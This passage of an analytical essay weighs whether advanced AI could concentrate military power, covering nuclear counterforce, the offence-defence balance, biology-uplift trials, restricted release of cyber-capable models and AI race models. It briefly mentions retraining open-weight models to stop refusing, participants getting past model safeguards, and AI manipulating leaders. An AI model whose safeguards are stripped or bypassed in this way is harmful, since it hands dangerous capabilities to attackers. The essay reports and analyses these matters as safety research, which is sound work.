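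Pimpale thinks AI could do most of the intellectual work of making military hardware by the mid-2030s. In the accounts of two rocket companies, he found that 28 to 48% of spending went to research and development and 21 to 22% to administration, sales and similar work. Only the remaining 31 to 51% went to production, including some engineers' wages. Components may become cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

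These figures suggest large savings, but perhaps not large enough. If AI made research and administration free, the two companies would still spend 31 to 51% of what they spend now. To reach the tenfold reduction that Pimpale predicts, the cost of production would also have to fall by 68 to 80%. Even a tenfold reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, whereas Pimpale's example assumes a hundredfold reduction. Still, equal prices might be enough for a leader with a much larger economy, which could match everything the rival built and have money left over.

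The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* claims that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean missile of a recent type, because it would have to spread them around the planet. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. The same interceptors could guard against launches from many places, but a rival could overwhelm them by launching many missiles from one area at once.

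In a longer version of his argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and adding thousands on the ground. If it takes 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop each missile, those in orbit could stop about 60 missiles launched together, or fewer if the missiles were faster. This would not protect the leader from an intact arsenal of several hundred missiles, but it might stop the few left after a very successful first strike, which is what Pimpale wants missile defence to do.

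He also expects AI to make the first strike more acceptable to those who would order it, because it might kill fewer people. More accurate weapons could have smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, though this estimate would mean little if the rival managed to retaliate.

### Countermeasures and untested plans

The rival would start responding before the leader had finished. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, it could use measures that need no advanced AI, such as building decoys, hanging netting over roads or making its missile trucks drive faster. The leader would have to overcome all these measures at once, because the rival would need only one to work. Iskander Rehman writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI can help hide weapons as well as find them, because it can produce convincing false signals and images.

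Decoys also worsen the cost-exchange ratio for the leader. If the leader can't tell a decoy from a missile, it has to spend as much to intercept the decoy, which may cost the rival far less than a missile. Pimpale's comparison of interceptor and missile costs therefore probably makes the leader's position look better than it is, unless AI becomes very good at spotting decoys. The rival can also build more weapons. In the third row of the table above, doubling the arsenal to 600 lowers the chance that no weapon gets through from 74% to 55%.

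Even a perfect missile defence would not protect the leader from nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks this is partly because Russia worries about American missile defence. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a rival's officers and leaders would defeat most precautions, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

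The leader could not rehearse the whole attack. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and he cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds of that. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only 37% of the time. Backups would improve these odds, but the leader would still have to know how reliable each step was. It could test parts of the plan, perhaps by using the AI to search for its own submarines, but these would not behave exactly like the rival's or use the same decoys.

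Lalwani imagined somebody telling the president that an AI knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. This seems a stronger objection than the ones about sensors and interceptors, because it applies even if the AI is right. An AI might earn some trust by correctly locating other hidden forces for years, but a president would reasonably worry that the rival had hidden its nuclear weapons more carefully than anything else.

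How sure the president would need to be depends partly on how much damage he would accept. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. The dominant one among academics holds that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the other 90% would hardly matter. The other, which has long influenced American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Its supporters also think American threats would be more believable if the country could limit the damage. On this view, an AI that could destroy 295 of 300 weapons would be valuable even if nobody could find the last five.

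The United States has had partial advantages before. It was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for some of the time between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. It did not attack in either case, which suggests that American leaders wanted much more than a good chance of success, though they may also have had moral and political reasons for restraint, as they did during the American nuclear monopoly.

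Other rulers might accept worse odds. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that a government with a fully automated economy would have less practical need to protect its civilians, as long as its leaders were safe. A dictator who had replaced his soldiers and workers with machines might therefore be harder to deter than any past ruler. This is speculative, but evidence about cautious democratic leaders may not apply after an AI-enabled coup.

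### The length of the lead and the speed of building

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could disarm a rival. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly try, and that a smaller lead would make disarming a rival harder. Winter-Levy accepts that a very rapid improvement in AI could create dangerous periods of vulnerability, so much of the disagreement is about speed. He thinks the danger depends on whether the leader can turn better AI into a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt.

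Pimpale estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States in AI. If AI steadily cut the cost of military hardware tenfold over ten years, and China got each improvement seven months late, Chinese hardware would cost only about 14% more than American hardware, other things being equal. If the tenfold reduction took two years instead, Chinese hardware would cost about twice as much as American hardware. The United States would gain a tenfold advantage only if costs fell tenfold every seven months or China dropped much further behind. The case for a disarming attack on China thus depends on a self-reinforcing lead like the one Sytsma modelled. Pimpale thinks one country may well gain such a lead, but there is little sign of it so far.

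The leader would also have to build the systems it needed. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. The Trump administration expected its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, to take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes as generous. Three years would give a rival time to add weapons or sabotage the project. Winter-Levy mentioned that a shield could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

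Pimpale compares a secret build-up by the leader with an open one. The secret one would give the rival less time to respond, but a single spy could ruin it, and it would be useless unless the leader actually launched a nuclear attack. The open one might persuade the rival to surrender without a war, but would also show the rival what to prepare for. Better software is easier to hide than thousands of satellites, so the greatest danger may come from a leader that already has most of the hardware it needs.

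The answer may also differ by country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China could probably preserve its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use any delay to improve its defences. Russia has far more nuclear weapons but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will fall behind economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. It predicts that the smaller nuclear powers will be even easier to overcome. In this account, nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is of little use if it cannot develop or obtain advanced AI.

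The prediction about Russia is doubtful. North Korea has fallen much further behind its enemies economically than the Soviet Union ever did, and its government has survived, though with Chinese food and fuel. The essay accepts that China could similarly help Russia by supplying computing power and advanced models. China would have a good reason to do so, because if America could disarm Russia, it might be able to disarm China next.

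Efforts to preserve deterrence could also be dangerous. A government that feared an attack on its command system might let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or automate the launch. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they will be to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A leader could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely merely by seeming close to being able to disarm its rival.

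### What nuclear weapons would leave open

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength counted for a great deal. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, as it probably would if its own survival were at stake. But the leader might care just as much as its rival about a distant island or a trade dispute.

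A leader could take advantage of this by making a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the leader combines these demands with propaganda and with deniable attacks that slow the rival's economy and military research. The risk is that nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke a nuclear war. That may depend on domestic politics or a ruler's sense of honour, so the leader's AI would have to predict or manipulate the decisions of a few people under great stress. According to the essay, AI is likely to be very persuasive, but rulers could protect themselves by consulting their own AI advisers.

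Winter-Levy described the record of coercing nuclear states with economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". The leader might do better using conventional force in places its rival valued less. Fearon thinks AI could help whoever uses it best to seize such territory, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that once both sides have the technology, it will favour defenders on land, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross the ground.

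Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others must depend on their own conventional forces or on allies, and a leader in AI could threaten both. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear powers usually use only conventional weapons when they fight in third countries, so the side with the better conventional forces can expect to win. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

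An alliance with a nuclear power gives a country some protection, but less than its own nuclear weapons would, because the ally has to be willing to risk its own cities to defend somebody else's. At present the ally can also send troops, aircraft and weapons, which lets it help before deciding whether to take that risk. If the leader's conventional forces became overwhelmingly better, such help would achieve little, and the ally might have to choose between threatening nuclear war and giving up. Its promises would become less believable even though its nuclear weapons still worked.

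States without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would be the most exposed. When the United States attacked Venezuela and Iran in 2026, neither could threaten American cities with nuclear retaliation. Iran kept fighting, but an attacker with an army of machines would be much harder to outlast.

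## Could AI favour smaller attackers over the leaders?

A leader in AI might easily overwhelm a country that has no nuclear weapons, but AI could also make the leader easier to hurt. A terrorist group, a criminal gang or a poor state usually lacks experts, and AI can supply expertise cheaply. The leader already employs thousands of experts, so the same AI may help it less. Pruet and colleagues warn that small groups might be able to develop destabilising military capabilities if the most important capabilities need few resources. They don't claim to know whether this is more likely than the opposite, in which only the United States and perhaps China could afford the most important capabilities.

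Suppose that each of 1,000 hostile groups has a 0.1% chance of carrying out a devastating attack this year. On average, one will succeed. If AI raised each group's chance to 1%, the average would rise to ten. AI might also raise a powerful state's chance of succeeding in some military operation from 50% to 80%. The state gains more percentage points, but the groups' chances rise tenfold. To prevent a disaster, defenders would have to stop every attempt.

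AI could make small groups much more destructive and still concentrate power in the leading states, because a group that wrecked a power grid or started an epidemic would not gain control of the country it attacked. Such attacks might even concentrate power further if frightened governments began to watch everyone, as Bostrom argues they might have to in a sufficiently "vulnerable world".

### The balance between attack and defence

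The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort on each side. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it for land warfare as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to take territory held by forces that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 and defending is cheaper.

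The balance between attack and defence differs from one kind of conflict to another. On land, defenders can stay behind cover while attackers expose themselves. In software, a defender can copy a fix to millions of computers for almost nothing, but an attacker can search for a computer whose owner forgot to install it. In biology, a disease spreads by itself, whereas people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The same improvement in AI could help defenders in one of these fields and attackers in another.

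States can fare better when attackers have a very large advantage than when they have a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to keep the peace and their wars are large. If attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. This offers little reassurance if the attacker is a terrorist group, which might not stop after a quick victory.

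### When more effort helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that a single ratio of attacker to defender spending often can't predict who wins, because the size of the conflict also matters. Even if an attacker with $3 million beats a defender with $1 million, an attacker with $6 million may lose to a defender with $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the enemy can walk around it, but a wall twice as long may keep the enemy out. They argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

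Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten crossings, only one division can usefully fight at each, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has one division, the attacker sends its whole force to one crossing, loses a fifth of it and gets 0.8 of a division through. If each side has three divisions, the attacker gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at each crossing, and no attackers get through.

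Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender finds and fixes a share d. If they search independently, the attacker is left with:

usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to use. Once both are very good, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. The second column of the table below shows this rise and fall in usable flaws when both sides find the same share of all flaws.

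This result assumes that computer owners install the fixes. The other two columns give the average number of usable flaws per computer if only some of them do.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Everyone installs the fixes | 80% install them | 50% install them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If half the owners or fewer install the fixes, better tools never reduce the average number of usable flaws. Defenders might then be worse off than before, even with an AI that can find every flaw in the world's software.

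The attacker and defender may differ in skill. If a capable attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender has fixed only 10, the attacker can use 81 on average. If a weak attacker finds 10 and the defender has fixed 90, the attacker can use one on average. This favours the leaders but does not make them safe. If each flaw has an independent 1% chance of being usable, the weak attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one it can use. Twenty weak attackers searching independently would together find about 88 of the 100 flaws, including eight or nine of the ten the defender had missed.

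Attackers and defenders might not search independently, however. If everyone uses similar AI tools, they may find mostly the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. Their simple model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them constantly, so a defender has to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Even after finding a flaw, an attacker may still have to get past other defences, and some flaws are useless without others.

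Some conflicts may never reach the stage at which defenders benefit. If firing one interceptor at each missile stops 90% of the missiles attacking a ship, one gets through from a salvo of 10 and 10 get through from a salvo of 100. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

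### Can AI turn novices into biologists?

The worry about small attackers is greatest in biology, where a single success could kill a very large number of people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading AI models. The other 76 had only the internet. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks requiring skills relevant to making a virus.

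The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had expected far more people to finish, and forecasters had too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biology specialists and people with good forecasting records, who predicted success rates of 27%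 with AI and 12% without.

There were some signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range was again wide (0.7 to 2.6). But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and those with AI became less confident in it over the weeks.

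The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and supplies, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a real attacker might have more training, more time or a team.

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Results from experts with only the internet were available for four sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

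One explanation for the difference between these two studies is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also blame bad advice. They re-examined the trial's records for one task that began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 members of the AI group as making the first choice correctly, but notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

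Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The newer models might therefore help novices more, though nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent biologists, but weak evidence about what AI can do now.

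The trial is also weak evidence about anyone other than novices. Trained people are better at recognising bad advice and asking useful questions, so AI might help them first. Writing for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors said that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run, and that researchers should start piloting them now. According to enikos.gr's Greek-language summary of *New York Times* reporting (September 2026), the Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. The summary also describes requests about pathogens that Anthropic had received from abroad, apparently from state laboratories.

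If states are among those asking AI for help, it may help moderately capable attackers more than the weakest ones. That would also change what defenders should do. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state.

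### The defenders' head start

Defenders could benefit if they received the best AI before attackers did. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave access only to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group that includes Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Glasswing members were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers had anything as good.

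The formula shows why even a temporary restriction might help. Suppose both sides can find 10 of 100 flaws, and a new model lets its users find 90. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers may have 81 usable flaws until defenders make and install more fixes. If defenders get it first and install their fixes before attackers catch up, attackers will have only nine.

The lead held by frontier models may not last long enough for defenders to secure their systems. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber operations by only a few months, whereas Anthropic said that defending the world's computer systems might take years. A model can report thousands of flaws quickly, but somebody has to check the reports, write the fixes and make sure that they don't break anything. A phone may then update itself overnight, but a hospital or water company may be using equipment that it can't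 easily switch off or that its manufacturer no longer supports.

Publishing a fix can also make organisations that haven't installed it easier to attack, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Project Glasswing may therefore most help organisations that were already good at security, and small attackers could choose other victims. AI could narrow this gap by writing and testing fixes, but someone would still have to pay for new equipment.

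Defenders would need another head start whenever a new model found flaws that earlier models had missed. Each time, the developer would have to decide who should get early access, as Anthropic did when it chose the first members of Project Glasswing. A company probably couldn't avoid favouring some countries and industries over others. A government that got early access could also use the model to attack. Restricting a model may therefore reduce the danger from small groups but create the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for coups.

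In biology, a head start of a few months may help less, because it takes time to build laboratories, stockpile equipment and produce vaccines. Some of this work has begun. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Sella Nevo of RAND told Hindustan Times that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological capabilities will advance, but that there is time now to build preventive infrastructure.

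Restricting the largest general models would also leave out specialised biology models. These can be relatively small, so a developer may not need the computing power that currently limits who can build a frontier model.

### Should developers release open-weight models?

If developers later publish equally capable models, restricted release can only delay access. The main argument against publishing a dangerous model is that nobody can take it back. METR's article points out that the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards if a later study reveals a problem. A published model may already be on thousands of private computers, and its users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer also can't see what they do with it, so Anthropic would probably not have discovered the Chinese espionage operation of 2025 if the attackers had been running an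 open-weight model.

Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too. A small software company or a poor country may never be invited to join something like Project Glasswing, but it can download a model and search its own code. Independent researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, and perhaps check it for hidden loyalties. Open models also make it harder for one company or government to have much better AI than everyone else. Someone who fears a coup more than a terrorist attack might reasonably accept some more danger from small groups in return.

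The safeguards on closed models are also less reliable than this debate sometimes assumes. Zhang reports that almost 90% of participants had little difficulty obtaining information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. That weakens the case for keeping models closed but doesn't remove it, since a company can improve a bad filter or ban a user.

Programmers had a similar argument about whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders, and Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the evidence as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary program, an AI model can help people attack things other than itself, but it is still useful to ask what defenders can do with a particular capability. If a model is good at finding software flaws and most people install fixes quickly, publishing it after a short delay might make everyone safer. If it would mainly help somebody make a disease, defenders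 may gain much less from it, and a delay of a few months might not be enough.

A developer could therefore publish most models immediately and hold back only those with especially dangerous abilities until defences had improved. But it would have to test for those abilities before release, and the laboratory trial took longer than companies usually wait between finishing a model and launching it. The delay would also work only if other companies that could build equally capable models waited too, because attackers could use whichever model was released first.

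## Are the most capable actors likely to be well-intentioned?

When developers withhold dangerous models from small groups, the leading companies and governments still have them. Whether this makes the world safer depends partly on how those leaders would use their superior power. Pessimists make three claims that people often confuse. Capability and good intentions may be unrelated, in which case the leader in AI is no more trustworthy than anyone else. Competition may favour the less scrupulous, so that the winner is probably worse than average. Power may also corrupt a winner who began with good intentions. Optimists reply that capability and good intentions often go together, because open societies are better at inventing things and attracting allies.

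These claims have different practical implications. If competition is the problem, slowing the race or making the rivals less hostile might help. Choosing a better winner achieves little if power corrupts whoever holds it.

### Ability without good intentions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He is writing about AI, but few people would deny that intelligent humans can be cruel. His argument shows that a brilliant tyrant is possible, but not how common one would be. If ability and intentions were independent, and 70% of the countries able to lead in AI were well-intentioned, the leader would have a 70% chance of being one of them. The remaining 30% risk would be too high if it meant permanent conquest, but it would be no higher than if the leader were picked from those countries at random.

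Before 1933, German scientists had won more Nobel prizes than those of any other country. Hitler came to power that January, and within months his government began to dismiss Jewish professors. A country's intentions can change much faster than its scientific ability, so a scientific lead is weak evidence of how the country will behave a few years later. But the case also gives the optimists some support, because the persecution damaged German science and some of the physicists who fled helped build the American atomic bomb.

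### A race in which caution is costly

The claim about competition has a simple mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

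score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose a careful team has a capability of 1.5 and takes every precaution, which lowers its score to 0.5. A careless team with a capability of 0.8 takes no precautions, so it scores 0.8 and wins. If the careful team's capability were 3, it would score 2 and win easily.

The careless team's victory is worthless, however, since its AI is certain to cause a disaster. The careful team could also see the danger coming and take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Each team values success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it feels about a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, e. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind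 who succeeds. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team chooses:

safety = lead over the next team ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

In the example, the careful team leads by 0.7. If e is 1, the careful team lowers its safety to 0.7, which raises its score to 0.8. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, so it gains nothing by trying. The careful team wins, but with a 30% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the careful team can take every precaution and still win, because the weaker team would rather see the careful team succeed than win with a very unsafe AI.

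The most capable team wins in every equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues study, so their model gives little support to the idea that careless teams beat capable ones. The danger is that a capable team becomes careless when a hostile rival is close behind.

The table below shows the chance of a disaster under their formulas when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

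| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Knowledge also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

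All the teams in this model understand the risk, but an overconfident team might think its AI was safe without any precautions. In the two-team example with e at 0.5, the careful team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.7 or stand aside while its rival caused a disaster. One team's mistake can therefore make a careful team less safe, even if the overconfident team loses.

### From safety to moral restraint

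Neglecting safety is an imperfect analogy for lacking scruples, so a race that favors careless teams won't necessarily favor ruthless ones. One difference is that a disaster hurts the team that causes it, which gives even a selfish team a reason to be careful. An aggressor may profit from its aggression, so self-interest restrains it less.

On the other hand, scruples don't always slow a team down. Refusing to steal a rival's model is a handicap during the race, but resolving not to conquer anyone afterwards is no disadvantage until the race is over. Competition therefore puts more pressure on scruples about how to win than on those about what to do after winning. This is only partly reassuring, since people willing to cheat to win may also be more willing to abuse the power that winning gives them.

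Scruples can also add to capability. If restraint lowers a team's capability by 0.5 points but attracts researchers, customers and allies who raise it by 0.6, the scrupulous team ends up more capable. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether this happens in practice.

### Who reaches the top

Leaders also compete with other people in their own country or company. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry about people who are narcissistic, manipulative, callous and sadistic, but disciplined enough to make long-term plans. They regard Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples, and think political upheaval helps such people take power.

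A small advantage in each contest can add up. Suppose 1% of ambitious people are ruthless, and ruthlessness doubles a person's chance of winning each of five promotions. Ruthless people would then be 32 times as likely as others to reach the top and would make up about 24% of the people there. But if ruthlessness raised the chance of each promotion by only 10%, they would make up just 1.6%.

In ordinary organisations, the advantage seems to be small. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly less effective once they did. Unlike Stalin, most managers can't have their rivals killed, so these results may be weak evidence about dictatorships. Althaus and Baumann's examples are more relevant to dictators, but they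 selected people for how they had behaved, so it is hard to tell how often cruel people fail to reach the top.

An AI-enabled coup would probably select people by their intentions more strongly than a business career does, because only those willing to seize a country would attempt one, even if others had the opportunity. The number of AI company leaders who could stage a coup alone therefore matters more than the average character of the group.

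### What power does to people

Some psychologists think power makes people pay less attention to others. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to remember either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who remembered having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it looked correct from their own point of view and backwards to anyone else. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated the experiment at about 20 universities and did not find the effect.

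Experiments that give people actual power over money are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would be paid. A leader could take more for himself by reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers or more freedom to decide did this more often. People who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

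Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), however, found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it was. Both findings come from situations with small stakes, and researchers can't randomly assign people to rule a country for 20 years. The evidence that power corrupts is strong enough that trusting a leader's character is unwise, but it doesn't show that power makes every leader worse.

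Power can also make somebody's behaviour worse without changing their character. A president might obey the courts because he respects them, or because the army would not help him defy them. In the second case, he might defy them if AI removed his need for the army's help. His past obedience would then have been misleading about his intentions, and the same is true of past restraint by a company or a country that has never been strong enough to get away with aggression.

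### The case for open societies

People who expect good intentions to go with capability usually have democracies in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for wanting the United States to win an AI race depends on liberal democracies being substantially less likely to misuse a decisive advantage. Democracies would plausibly at least be formidable competitors, because scientists can criticise official ideas, talented foreigners want to move there, and investors have some protection from the government. Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that countries that become democratic are about 20% richer per person after 25 years than they would otherwise have been.

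Allies add to this strength. The American lead in AI relies on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, and a country that seemed likely to conquer its suppliers could not count on them for long. Yet China, which has neither free elections nor a free press, is the second most capable country in AI.

Democracies also seem to do well in war. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states from 1816 to 1987.

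| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when it was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Democracies started only 15 of these wars, so a few different outcomes would change the first figure a lot. Reiter and Stam think elected leaders start wars only when they are confident of winning, because voters punish defeat. They also think soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle. They don't find that richer economies or better allies explain the victories, so their results support only part of the optimists' argument.

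In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Alexander Downes (2009) reanalysed the data behind Reiter and Stam's finding that democracies are more likely to win wars. Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw, and had counted countries that joined a war later as either starting it or being attacked. When Downes included draws and put the later joiners in a separate group, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also described how President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts about victory, partly to protect his domestic programme. Reiter and Stam defended their findings in a reply. With so few wars, the data can't rule out a real advantage for democracies, but whether one appears depends on debatable choices about including draws and classifying later joiners.

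Even the original figures measure success, not good intentions. After the United States defeated Spain in 1898, it took the Philippines and fought the Filipinos who wanted independence. If Reiter and Stam are right that democratic leaders are cautious because they fear defeat, a large lead in AI could make them less cautious, since many more wars would look easy to win. They might also become less accountable. Amadori and colleagues warn that any group controlling a superintelligence could become powerful enough to ignore the usual political checks.

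Autocracy can also help innovation, at least in technologies that autocrats want. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. After local unrest, officials bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases made later unrest less likely. The contracts gave companies money and data to improve their products. These companies then developed more new software, for private customers as well as the government, and became more likely to export.

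This is a clear exception to the idea that repression holds back technology. The exception may not extend to all AI, because the police are unusually important customers for facial recognition and have huge collections of images. Censorship might be a greater handicap for a language model that is supposed to answer any question. But an autocracy can stay close to the leaders without being the best at everything, and technology may make its rulers more secure at home even if it gives them no advantage abroad.

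### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument about scruples and competition became a practical one in the United States in 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He said the department must use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI would not behave quite as its users intended. A team in the race model would reason much the same way if it thought a rival was close behind.

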